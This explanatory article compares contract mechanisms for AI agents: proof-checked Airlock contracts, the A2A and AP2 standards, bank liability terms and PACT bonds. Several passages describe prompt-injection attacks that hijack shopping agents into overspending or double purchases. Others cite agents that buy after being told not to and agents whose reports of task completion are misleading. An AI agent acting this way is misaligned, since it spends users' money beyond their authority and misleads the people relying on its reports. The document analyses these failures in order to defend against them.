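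Neither guarantee makes the agent do the work. An agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks no clause, and the family gets its 300 euros back but has no trip. A gate that can only block actions can enforce what computer scientists call safety (nothing forbidden happens) but not liveness (something good eventually happens).

Ciliberto and colleagues have also written their theory in Lean, a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that can check every step of a proof. Their repository contains the formal definitions and checked proofs, links them to the corresponding results in the paper, and states their assumptions. Lean can handle much longer arguments than these. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a project to translate a 129-page proof into a form a computer can check, and Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines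 of code*, reports that this took Claude 11 days. A Lean proof makes an error in the reasoning from the assumptions to the theorem very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true of a particular booking service.

### When the records are right and the world is not

B is a condition on records, so it protects the family's bank account only under two further assumptions. The first, fidelity, is that the records remain accurate. The second, adequacy, is that if accurate records satisfy the clauses, the family has the protection it wanted.

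The budget shows how this can work. Before the agent pays for Aurora, the payment tool enters 900 euros in a ledger, and only then asks the payment provider for a single-use card with a limit of 900 euros. For every payment, this gives:

amount charged ≤ card limit ≤ ledger entry

The total charged across all payments can't exceed the total in the ledger, which B keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The order matters because the hotel might charge the card before the provider's confirmation arrives. But if the provider lets hotels exceed a card's limit by 5%, Aurora could charge 945 euros against an entry of 900, and the total could pass 2,000 without violating any clause in the records. To prevent this, the tool would have to enter 945 euros from the start.

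Hotel bookings are harder because a signed confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but not that the hotel will keep the room. If the hotel cancels and the records still list the booking as confirmed, the agent can prove Goal(x) and the agency collects its fee. To rule this out, Ciliberto and colleagues have to assume that the hotel holds every confirmed room until a stated time. Somebody has to promise this, and no proof inside the Airlock can make the hotel comply.

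Every proof about software has this limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of one type of computer. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) had already considered how to write consistent policies and how to reason about whether the host system meets its obligations.

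### What the parties still have to trust

The family and the agency don't have to trust each other's agents, but they both have to trust the Airlock. Its software is open, and they can use remote attestation to check that the host is running the published version. The host's processor measures the software it loads and signs the result, which each party compares with the published version before signing the contract. Anyone can therefore host an Airlock, although the parties still rely on the processor's maker and on the processor being secure.

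Attestation fits this design better than program equilibrium, because the parties attest only the Airlock and the agency can keep its model secret.

The agent must also have no way around the Airlock. If the agency's agent had its own password for the payment account, it could spend money without a proof. Information can also escape if another company runs the agent's model, because that company receives everything the agent sees. The travel contract hides the passport's contents from the agent, but in the data job the model would probably have to read customer records, so the buyer would have to accept the model's provider as a recipient of those records.

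Mistakes in the tool descriptions are more likely to cause trouble. Suppose the booking tool also sends the hotel a copy of the traveller's passport, and its model omits this. The agent can then give a valid proof for each booking even though every hotel receives the passport. Ciliberto and colleagues want developers to publish tools in reusable modules, with a model and proofs for each, so that the parties to a new contract don't have to describe a payment service from scratch. They also want the parties to record who is responsible for each remaining assumption and which risks they accept.

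The expert's verdict counts as true even if it is wrong about the hotel. Once the tool has recorded a rating, the agent can't keep asking for a better one. However, a hotel could still write its description to get a higher rating from the model. The parties can test the expert on borderline and misleading examples before they sign, but no proof can show whether its ratings match the family's taste.

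The clauses also have to express what the parties meant. The formula for the travel contract's goal doesn't mention a destination, so three nights in three different countries would satisfy it. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest "formalizer agents" that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for useless trips that satisfy them. Such agents might catch the missing destination, but nobody has tested them in this role. They would have more trouble with situations the parties haven't thought of, which leave every contract incomplete.

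### Preventing a breach or paying for it

Legal contracts work mostly through the consequences of a breach. A company has a reason to perform if it may otherwise have to pay compensation. Ciliberto and colleagues object that an agent has no such reason of its own, and that money can't undo every harm. Once a stranger has a copy of the family's passport, compensation won't get it back. Prevention is most useful for harms like this one, which are easy to describe in advance and hard to repair.

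The design would address several of the two companies' worries about the data job. The contract could restrict the customer records to named recipients. The finished file could stay in the Airlock until it passes the agreed test, and the settlement could then send the file to the buyer and 180 dollars to the seller. The seller would no longer risk handing over the file without being paid, and the buyer wouldn't pay for a file that fails the test.

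It would not ensure that a clean file exists on 14 November. If the seller fails, the buyer gets its 180 dollars back and has to look for another seller. If addresses that pass the test turn out to be wrong, the contract doesn't cover the buyer's losses from misdirected goods.

The travel contract also leaves losses with the family. Suppose the agent books Aurora for 900 euros and the consulate then refuses the visa. The Airlock returns the 300 euros in escrow, but no term covers the 900 euros. Unless the hotel gives a refund, the family pays for a room it can't use, although nobody has breached anything.

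Ciliberto and colleagues suggest deposits, insurance and automatic refunds for failures that the records can establish, but leave their design to others. An automatic refund would need the same analysis as any other tool, since a wrong record could trigger it.

Prevention can also enforce bad agreements. Two sellers could use an Airlock to keep each other to a fixed price, so the paper suggests requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts.

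### Smart contracts and policy engines

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital money and release it automatically, so it could handle the 300 euros in escrow. But it controls only what happens on the ledger, so it can't stop an agent from emailing a passport. The Airlock can, because the email has to go through one of its tools. It can also use a blockchain for payments. Both need outside reports to establish that the consulate has granted a visa, so a false report would be a problem for either.

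Ideally, nobody can change a smart contract after its release, but this also prevents anyone from correcting its bugs. In *Proof-Carrying Smart Contracts*, Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues propose keeping the specification fixed instead, and accepting new code if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. The Airlock extends this idea from code to behaviour. The parties fix what must remain true, and the agent can change its plan after every call.

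A policy engine permits or blocks each call using rules written in advance, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything. In the paper's comparison, a policy for the travel contract caps each night at 600 euros. This keeps the total at or below 1,800 euros, but it rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500 euros. The Airlock would accept those bookings, which total 1,900 euros and stay within the budget.

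The example makes policy engines look worse than they are. An engine could add each new booking to the total and compare the result with 2,000 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that an engine can enforce the exact condition if somebody has derived it and a program can decide whether it holds. Every clause in the travel contract is simple enough for this, so proofs add little to it. But somebody has to derive the right rules for a policy engine from the contract and show that they are safe.

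Proofs should help more when it is hard to say in advance which actions are safe. For a self-driving car, it is easy to forbid crashes but very hard to list every situation where accelerating, braking or steering would cause one. The paper proves that, given the same tool models and the same view, no safe rule can permit a call that the obligation excludes. If no program can decide the obligation in general, any automatic rule must either allow an unsafe call or reject some safe ones.

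This freedom has a drawback. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the software verification company Galois explains that a more general mathematical system can express more than a restricted one, but reasoning in it is harder to automate. An agent under a contract with difficult clauses may therefore be unable to prove that an action is safe, even when it is.

### What remains untested

Ciliberto and colleagues report no trial in which agents carry out jobs under such contracts. The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, so we don't know how often an agent would find its proofs in time, how much this would cost, or how many jobs it would finish. For a simple booking, the proof should be short and cheap to produce. Claude's work on libraries and on Fermat's Last Theorem shows that models can also produce enormous proofs, but each was a one-off project. An agent in an Airlock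 needs a new proof for every call, and a late proof is useless because the state may have changed.

The paper lists measures for a proper evaluation, including the cost of writing the contract and the number of safe calls that the Airlock refuses. It recommends reporting completed tasks alongside violations, because a system that refuses everything commits no violations. The judge model in the ContrAgent experiment came close to refusing everything.

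The theory also covers only one agent under one contract. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi leave subcontracts and shared resources to a second paper. Suppose the agency hires a visa specialist, and each company runs its agent in its own Airlock but draws on the same budget of 2,000 euros. Both agents see that 1,000 euros are committed, and each proves that a payment of 600 euros would bring the total to 1,600. If both pay, the total reaches 2,200 euros. The tool models could prevent this overrun by allowing for the other agent's spending. But if the other agent might spend the rest of the budget at any moment, neither agent could prove that any payment was safe.

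## What today's agent standards sign: A2A and the Agent Payments Protocol

Companies that connect their agents today use open standards, which are much simpler than proofs. These standards fix the format of tasks, messages and payment instructions, and some of the resulting records are digitally signed. Most of the signatures establish who is acting or what a user has allowed. A merchant's signature on an order is the closest to a promise to deliver.

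### Three standards and who governs them

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant that urgently needs ingredients. Its agent reads the restaurant's stock records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through Agent2Agent (A2A). After the agent chooses a supplier, the Universal Commerce Protocol structures the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles payment authorisation.

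| Standard | What it connects | Current version | Governed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An agent and its tools or data | 28 July 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| A2A | Two agents | 1.0, March 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| AP2 | A shopping agent, a merchant and payment companies | 0.2, April 2026 | FIDO Alliance |

Each of the three protocols began at a single company. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) identifies the July version as the latest. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Google also created AP2 and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates AP2 version 0.2 to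 28 April.

A2A is already in everyday use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps. AP2 is at an earlier stage, and its published code samples use simulated payment companies.

### What an A2A card and task record contain

An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a short file at a fixed location on its owner's website. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the standard treats the other agent as opaque. The client sees the card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's model, memory or tools. The data job might go like this:

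1. The buyer's agent fetches the seller's card, which lists a skill called "clean customer records", the file types it accepts and how to log in.
2. The buyer's agent sends a message with the file. The seller's system creates a task and marks it "submitted", then "working".
3. The seller's agent can't tell whether 03-07 means March or July. It changes the state to "input required" and waits for an answer.
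4. It attaches the finished file and marks the task "completed".

The other final states are "failed", "canceled" and "rejected". The seller's agent reports the state, so "completed" shows only that this agent reported success. Smyth and colleagues found that such reports are often misleading. The buyer has to start a new task to complain, because version 1.0 treats any further message to a finished task as an error.

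The buyer can also request cancellation, and the seller can reject a task it has already begun if it decides it can't or won't continue. As in the Contract Net of 1980, neither side owes compensation for this under the protocol.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field in the standard's records, which makes it possible to compare them with the parts of a contract.

| Part of a contract | What A2A records | What the data job would still need |
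|---|---|---|
| Parties | The agent's name and, optionally, its company and a signature | A company that accepts responsibility |
| Preconditions | Accepted file types and login method | The buyer's money set aside |
| Guarantees | A description of each skill | A standard for clean records and a deadline |
| Invariants | Rules on who may contact the agent | Confidentiality of the records |
| Verifier | None | An auditor or an agreed test |
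| Remedy | None | A refund or a claim on a deposit |

The schema describes skills as behaviours an agent is "likely to succeed at", which is closer to advertising than to a guarantee. Ghumare compares the example requests in a skill to product copy, but calls the card's list of capabilities "a promise, not a wish list", and the protocol does define errors for unsupported functions. But these capabilities concern communication, such as whether the agent can send live updates, so an agent can provide all of them and still return a useless file.

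Since version 1.0, a seller can sign its card, which helps against impostors but doesn't turn a description of a skill into a guarantee.

Companies could add missing terms, such as a deadline, an acceptance test and a refund rule, through an extension to the protocol. A card can declare an extension and mark it as required, in which case a client must comply with it. However, both companies would have to support the same extension, and the core standard doesn't supply one with these terms.

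### A 199-dollar purchase under AP2

AP2 is an extension of this kind for payments. Its main records are mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. An open mandate of either type sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed one approves a specific purchase. Descriptions from 2025 use the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

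AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for the purchase of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The user approves the limits in advance and is absent when the agent buys the sneakers.

| Record | Who signs it | What it fixes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The user's approval screen | One pair of this model in women's size 9, from Demo Merchant, within an hour |
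| Open payment mandate | The user's approval screen | At most $200, to Demo Merchant, for a purchase under the open checkout mandate |
| Checkout | The merchant | One pair for $199, standard shipping and 30-day returns |
| Closed payment mandate | The shopping agent | $199 from the card ending in 4242, for this checkout |
| Closed checkout mandate | The shopping agent | Acceptance of this checkout |
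| Payment receipt | The merchant's payment processor | Whether the payment succeeded |
| Checkout receipt | The merchant | Whether the merchant accepted the order, and its number |

The user's digital wallet, or another company that holds the card details, checks both payment mandates and issues a payment token for this purchase. The merchant checks both checkout mandates and starts the payment. The processor then checks that the payment belongs to the same checkout. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, so an attacker can't attach the payment to a different basket.

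If the price rose to $205, the wallet would have to refuse the payment. If the user were present, the agent would show them the finished checkout, and they would approve the closed mandates directly. A merchant that is unsure about the limits can ask for the user to return and confirm.

AP2 allows the approval screen to sign the open mandates with either the user's own credential or a key that belongs to the agent's provider. When it uses the provider's key, as in the sneaker example, the company that supplies the agent also vouches for the user's approval. If the user later denies approving the purchase, the main evidence comes from a company whose product is at issue.

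### Authority to act and a promise to perform

A mandate records what an agent may do, which gives the merchant a reason to accept the order and the wallet provider a reason to release the money. It doesn't oblige the agent to find good sneakers or to do anything else. If the agent does nothing for an hour, the mandates expire and nobody has breached them.

According to the documentation, the merchant's signature on the checkout, by contrast, signals that the merchant will fulfil the order. In Singh's terms, this is close to a commitment to deliver one pair of size 9 sneakers if the user pays $199. But AP2 has no procedure for deciding whether the merchant kept it, and no remedy of its own if the merchant didn't.

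AP2 leaves the content of the checkout open, so the seller in the data job could sign an order that includes the 14 November deadline and the hash of the acceptance test. The buyer would then have good evidence of the promise. But no step in AP2 runs the test before payment, and an ordinary card payment would normally go through before the seller had cleaned any records. The buyer would have to enforce the promise by other means.

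### What the records prove in a dispute

After a complaint, an investigator recomputes the hash of the checkout and checks that both mandates and both receipts refer to the same purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the result as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw, though how useful that evidence is depends on the complaint.

| The user's complaint | What the sneaker records establish |
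|---|---|
| The merchant charged $249 | The user's limit was $200 and the signed price was $199 |
| The agent bought from the wrong shop | The user had allowed only Demo Merchant |
| The wrong size arrived | The order was for size 9, but nothing shows what was in the box |
| The user had asked for size 8 | The approved mandate specified size 9 |

The last complaint is the hardest for the user. A mandate's standard fields don't include the user's original request, so an agent can misread size 8 as size 9 and still get a valid approval. In the sample, the size appears in the product code but not in the product's title, so an approval screen that showed only the title would hide the mistake.

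Collecting the evidence may also take work. The merchant can supply the checkout records and the payment companies the payment records, but only the shopping agent is likely to have both. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves storing and retrieving records, and resolving disputes, to others. According to AP2's documentation, the card network is expected to judge disputes using the mandates as evidence.

#### When an attacker controls the agent

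AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, which is hidden instructions in text that an agent reads. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code to check the mandates. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to spend $900 on sneakers, the $200 limit still holds. This design is sensible because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the trick.

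The protection against repeated purchases is weaker. Suppose the hijacked agent tries to use one open mandate for two $199 purchases at the same time. Each is within the $200 limit, but together they cost $398. AP2 forbids the agent to sign the second purchase unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. But this rule applies to the part of the agent that runs on the language model, which is the part the attacker has hijacked. The documentation suggests one possible design in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Without such code, the user depends on the payment companies to reject the second purchase, which the specification doesn't require them to do. The documentation describes defences against each threat but reports no tests of them.

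### A bad choice within the limits

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

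This can happen because many shops accept an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for any purchase. Luitel wants a verifiable link between the user, the agent and the task, with limits that the system checks before each action. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep records of what they do for users, but Luitel points out that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

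AP2 would guard fairly well against the shirt purchase. A retailer that follows AP2 must receive a checkout mandate before completing the order, and a user who only wanted a search would not have signed one. But the agent could still buy the shirt from a retailer that accepts the old token without a mandate.

It does much less for a user whose agent has permission to buy and chooses badly. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant supplied what the agent ordered.

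Version 0.2 has two standard limits for a checkout, one on the merchants and one on the items. Its standard limits for payments include the amount, the payee and the date. The budget would fit, but none of these limits can directly express "refundable" or "near the beach". The user could list the exact flights and hotel, but would then have done most of the agent's work. Companies can define new limits, but a merchant must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. A rule such as "refundable bookings only" would therefore block every purchase until merchants added support for it.

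Like the travel contract in the Airlock, even a detailed mandate would let the agent favour a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission, so a valid signature can't prove that the agent acted in the user's interest.

Wagman proposes that mandates should record the user's priorities and say when the agent must ask. Rules agreed in advance would then assign any loss, perhaps to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies similarly made businesses that had not adopted chip cards bear certain fraud losses. Assigning the loss would be harder in the holiday example, because the user may have given a vague instruction, the agent may have misread a clear one, and the airline's agent may have exploited the confusion. Wagman doubts that private standards will settle who bears the loss, since every company involved would prefer someone else to pay.

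One way to limit the problem is to have the user approve purchases. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires approval for every purchase. A user could catch a booking for the wrong weekend if the approval screen showed the dates clearly, but would have to check each booking. Wagman argues that an agent that needs this much approval does little more than speed up checkout.

### Who pays now

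In the autumn of 2026, several large US banks began restricting AI agents' access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms. Bank of America was limiting agents until it had worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block them. The banks also have a commercial interest in restricting agents, because an agent could move idle savings to an account that pays more.

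In November, banks changed their customer terms. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, summarises a TechCrunch report on the changes:

- **Citi** makes customers responsible for what an outside agent does with the access they gave it. If the agent leaks their login details or somebody hacks it, they are also responsible for what the hackers do.
- **PNC** changed its terms in the same week to make customers responsible for outside agents' actions.
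- **Citizens** emailed its customers a similar warning.

The banks say they won't reverse transactions that an automated assistant started, even by mistake. Wells Fargo's new terms were to take effect on 24 November, according to 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

Citi's own agents are exempt from the added liability. This is arguably reasonable, since Citi can test and monitor its own software but not third parties'. But the exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent even if a competitor's is better.

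US law may override these terms, because it gives consumers some rights that a bank's terms can't remove. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer from a bank account loses at most $50. A transfer counts as unauthorised if somebody else started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. However, the protection doesn't cover transfers by a person the consumer gave access to, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. The official commentary applies this exception even when the person goes beyond the consumer's instructions.

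These rules suggest different answers for different agent failures. The badly chosen holiday was authorised, so the rules on unauthorised transfers don't help. If an agent with the customer's login sends money that the customer told it not to send, the customer may bear the loss under the exception, although it is unsettled whether the exception covers software or the company that runs it. Citi's clause on hacking looks the most open to challenge, because the customer gave access to the agent and not to the thief. The bank could reply that the transfer came through a tool the customer chose to trust.

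Separate rules for credit cards also cap a consumer's loss from unauthorised use at $50 and let consumers dispute charges for goods that never arrive. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

The buyer in the data job is a company, so the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't protect its bank account. Even a consumer would get little help from the Act over a spoiled file, because the buyer's agent had permission to pay the 180 dollars. The buyer's complaint is that the seller did the work badly, so its claim depends on what the seller promised and what the two companies agreed should happen if the seller broke that promise.

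## PACT: a proposal that puts liability in the contract

Under PACT, the two companies settle both points before work starts, and a contract that doesn't allocate liability is invalid. Sharma, an independent author, published the current version on 4 September 2026. It is an experimental draft that expires on 8 March 2027. PACT leaves identity, payment and the authority to spend to other standards, so the buyer's agent might use a payment mandate to fund a PACT contract.

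### From signature to final payment

A facilitator holds the money and applies the agreed rules, while a separate verifier judges the work. The data job would go like this:

1. Both companies sign a record that fixes the price, the deadline, the job description, the acceptance test and the liability terms.
2. The buyer puts 180 dollars in escrow. The seller posts a bond of 18 dollars and a separate fund of 50 cents to pay for checking.
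3. The seller delivers the file with its test results and a signed record. The record includes a hash of the input, so that nobody can later judge the seller on data it never received.
4. The verifier runs the agreed test and signs a verdict of pass or fail.
5. After a pass, the facilitator pays the seller 180 dollars but keeps the bond.
6. For an hour after the verdict, anyone can challenge it with evidence that the file fails the test. An independent verifier decides the challenge, and the new verdict replaces the old one.
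7. If no challenge succeeds, the facilitator returns the bond. It also signs a record of the outcome, and a seller that lost its bond can't block this record by refusing to sign.

After a fail or a successful challenge, the facilitator makes payments in a fixed order. The table applies that order to the terms of Sharma's example.

| Payment, in order | File fails before the seller is paid | Challenge overturns a pass |
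|---|---|---|
| Price still in escrow, to the buyer | $180 | $0 |
| Challenger's costs, from the checking fund | $0 | Up to $0.50 |
| Restitution to the buyer, from the bond | $0 | $18 |
| Bounty to the challenger, from the rest of the bond | $0 | $0 |
| Remainder of the bond, to an outside account | $18 | $0 |

In the first case, the buyer gets its own money back but nothing for the delay, because the example limits restitution to money the seller has already received. The bond goes to neither company, a default Sharma chose because a buyer that profits from a failure has a reason to invent one. In the second case, the seller already has the 180 dollars, so the buyer recovers 18 dollars and loses the other 162.

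The same limit seems to let a seller deliver nothing and keep its bond. When a deadline passes, the facilitator takes the bond only up to the restitution limit, which is zero if the seller has received no money. Read literally, these terms would return all 18 dollars to the seller. The companies could put the bond at risk by basing restitution on the full price instead.

These rules correct Sharma's first version, from July 2026, in which the facilitator paid sellers before anyone checked the work and a cheated buyer received nothing from the bond.

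### How large the bond has to be

Let P be the price, C the seller's cost of doing the job honestly, B the bond, E any money the seller receives before the verdict, and q the detection probability. Suppose cheating costs the seller nothing.

An honest seller earns P − C. A cheat goes undetected with probability 1 − q and earns P. With probability q it is caught, keeps E and loses B. Its expected earnings are therefore (1 − q)P + q(E − B), and honesty pays at least as well when:

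```
P − C  ≥  (1 − q)P + q(E − B)

q(P − E + B)  ≥  C
```

The left side of the second line is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it saves by not doing the work. If honest cleaning costs 100 dollars, the 18-dollar bond is enough when q × 198 is at least 100, so q must be at least about 0.51.

The facilitator can't check this condition, because only the seller knows C. But a sensible seller doesn't take a job that costs more than it pays, so C is at most P. Putting P in place of C gives a stricter rule that uses only public numbers:

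```
B  ≥  P(1 − q)/q + E
```

The facilitator must refuse any contract that breaks this rule. For a price of 180 dollars, it requires these bonds:

| Detection probability | Bond if the seller is paid after the verdict | Bond if the seller gets $90 early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $90 |
| 0.91 | $18 | $108 |
| 0.9 | $20 | $110 |
| 0.5 | $180 | $270 |

A bond of 10% of the price, which Sharma calls the conventional figure, therefore works only if the system catches about 91% of cheats. Each dollar paid early raises the required bond by a dollar, because the facilitator can't take that money back.

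Sharma traces the rule to Jeremy Bentham and to 2008 work on outsourced computing, and claims only the term E as new.

Its weak point is q, because the facilitator checks the bond using a value of q that the companies declare themselves. In the example they declare 1, on the grounds that a verifier tests every delivery. The rule then requires no bond, so deterrence depends entirely on how well the verifier works.

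### When the verifier makes mistakes

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an automatic verifier catches violations. In its scheme, the company that runs an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules, such as emailing only approved recipients, and deposits a reserve. A user who notices a violation files a claim. The verifier then checks a log of the agent's tool calls against the rule, and the user receives a fixed payout if the claim is valid.

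They tested the rules on recorded runs from three benchmarks. "Improved logs" record facts such as the user's consent as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. The last column shows the result of applying Sharma's rule to each detection rate.

| Test | Violating runs detected | Bond for a $180 job |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through hidden instructions | 93% | $13 |
| Customer service, ordinary logs | 18% | $827 |
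| Customer service, improved logs | 60% | $121 |
| All tests, ordinary logs | 64% | $103 |
| All tests, improved logs | 80% | $45 |

An acceptance test on a finished file could do better than these rates, since it doesn't have to reconstruct what an agent did. But the rates also leave out part of q, because they hold only when somebody files a claim, the verifier is honest and the log is accurate.

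The verifier also raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without a violation, which Sharma's rule does not account for. If an honest seller loses the price and the bond with probability f, honesty has a smaller advantage over cheating, and q − f replaces q in the condition for a seller paid after the verdict. This change raises the bond required with improved logs from 45 to 68 dollars. A careful seller would also want a higher price to cover occasional wrongful losses.

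### What it costs to check

PACT lets outsiders challenge a verdict, but an outsider has to pay for a check before knowing whether it will find anything. Suppose the bounty is the whole 18-dollar bond, which is more than it would be in the example. If one file in ten is bad, an outsider earns 1.80 dollars per check on average, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The same calculation explains the three cost ranges that Sharma distinguishes.

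| Cost of one check | Share of bad files at which outsiders break even | Sharma's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.18 (0.1% of the price) | 1% | Check every delivery; the bond only has to cover harm |
| $1.80 (1%) | 10% | Check a sample; keeping fraud rare takes a bond close to the price |
| $18 (10%) | 100% | No bond that a seller would post makes outside checking worthwhile |

In the middle row, outsiders would need a bounty of 180 dollars to keep checking when only one file in a hundred is bad.

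If a contract uses sampling, the buyer commits to a secret number before delivery. This number and the hash of the delivery together determine whether the verifier checks the file, so neither company can influence the selection. Testing only half of the files, at 1.80 dollars each, would save an average of 90 cents per job but raise the required bond from zero to 180 dollars.

The cost of checking depends more on the method than on the job. Cleaning the two million records again and comparing the results costs about as much as the original work. Running the agreed test costs a small fraction of a percent of the job's price, and the 50-cent fund in the example is 0.28%. Sharma therefore recommends the cheapest check that catches the failures the parties care about. For the data job, this is a test of formats and completeness, which won't detect outdated addresses.

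Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. Checking is a waste of money if nobody cheats, but without checks, cheating is profitable. The dilemma affects optimistic rollups, services that accept a batch of transactions unless somebody proves an error in time. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) shows that the parties have no incentive to behave as intended, even with just one submitting transactions and one checking them. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) explicitly reward the checkers for their service.

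Sharma acknowledges the problem and forbids contracts that rely only on outside challengers. Outsiders couldn't check the data job anyway, because they would need to see the confidential customer records.

### When a bribe beats the bounty

An outsider who finds a fraud may earn more by keeping quiet. Suppose the bounty is 10 dollars and the seller, already paid, stands to lose its 18-dollar bond. The seller can offer the finder 14 dollars for silence, which leaves each of them 4 dollars better off than a report would. A bribe can benefit both whenever the bounty is smaller than the seller's possible loss. Raising the bounty to match that loss would leave nothing for the buyer and would encourage false challenges.

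PACT has two countermeasures. The first is to pay the full bounty to everyone who independently finds the fraud. With three finders, the seller would have to pay more than 30 dollars for their silence to protect an 18-dollar bond. But the bond can't cover three 10-dollar bounties. In the worked example, restitution uses up the whole bond before any bounty is paid, and the contract format has no field for the bounty's size.

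The second is to let the buyer challenge the verdict in its own contract. The buyer would recover 18 dollars by challenging, so it won't accept less to stay silent, and the seller would lose only 18 dollars. The seller therefore can't gain by bribing the buyer, but this only helps if the buyer finds the fault within the hour. Sharma concedes that a determined seller facing a single finder can still pay that finder to stay silent.

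A dishonest seller has more reason to corrupt the verifier. Before the verdict, a seller with a worthless file stands to lose $198, counting the price and the bond, while the fund that pays for checking holds 50 cents. PACT requires the verifier to be independent and checks this by comparing the parties' identifiers. The comparison would expose a seller that names itself as the verifier, but it wouldn't reveal a payment between the seller and the verifier or a common owner.

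Both companies must also trust the facilitator, which could steal the price, the bond and the fund. Its signed records would help prove the theft, but PACT provides no way to get the money back.

### Subcontractors

Suppose the seller hires one agent to remove duplicates and another to correct addresses, each under a separate PACT contract. The seller's liability to the buyer is capped at 180 dollars, and each subcontractor's liability to the seller is capped at 60 dollars.

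If both subcontractors fail and pay in full, the seller recovers 120 dollars. It may owe the buyer 180 dollars, so it would have to cover the other 60 itself. A cap also doesn't guarantee that the seller will recover the full capped amount. If each subcontractor has posted a bond of 6 dollars, the seller can count on only 12 dollars, apart from getting back its own payments to them.

The subcontractor compensates the seller, who can use that compensation to pay the buyer. But this doesn't reduce the seller's duty to the buyer, and the buyer doesn't have to wait for the subcontracts to be settled. Without this rule, a seller could subcontract the job to a shell company it controls, let the shell fail, and offer the shell's one-dollar bond as the buyer's entire remedy. Singh reached the same principle for commitments, where a debtor that delegates a commitment remains responsible for it.

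The facilitator also checks that the buyer in a subcontract is the seller in the main contract. Otherwise, anyone could attach a failing subcontract to a competitor's job and cost the competitor its bond.

Subcontracts need earlier deadlines, because any dispute over them must end before the main contract's challenge period does. In the example, a challenge period lasts one hour and a dispute can take a day. If the main contract is due at the start of 14 November, a subcontract with the same terms must be due before the start of 13 November. Each further level of subcontracting moves the deadline another day earlier, and PACT allows eight levels unless the facilitator sets a different limit.

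### Losses beyond the bond and sellers without one

Sharma leaves losses above the 180-dollar cap, such as the 50,000 dollars' worth of misdirected goods, to other remedies. A customer whose address leaks gets nothing under the contract, because they aren't a party to it. The companies could agree on a higher cap, but few sellers would deposit 50,000 dollars for a job that pays 180.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) restricts its scheme, Recourse, to damage that the parties can limit and measure in advance. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, for example, the software first restores a backup, and the bond then pays for any rows and working time still lost. Recourse excludes leaks and irreversible transfers, however high the payout cap.

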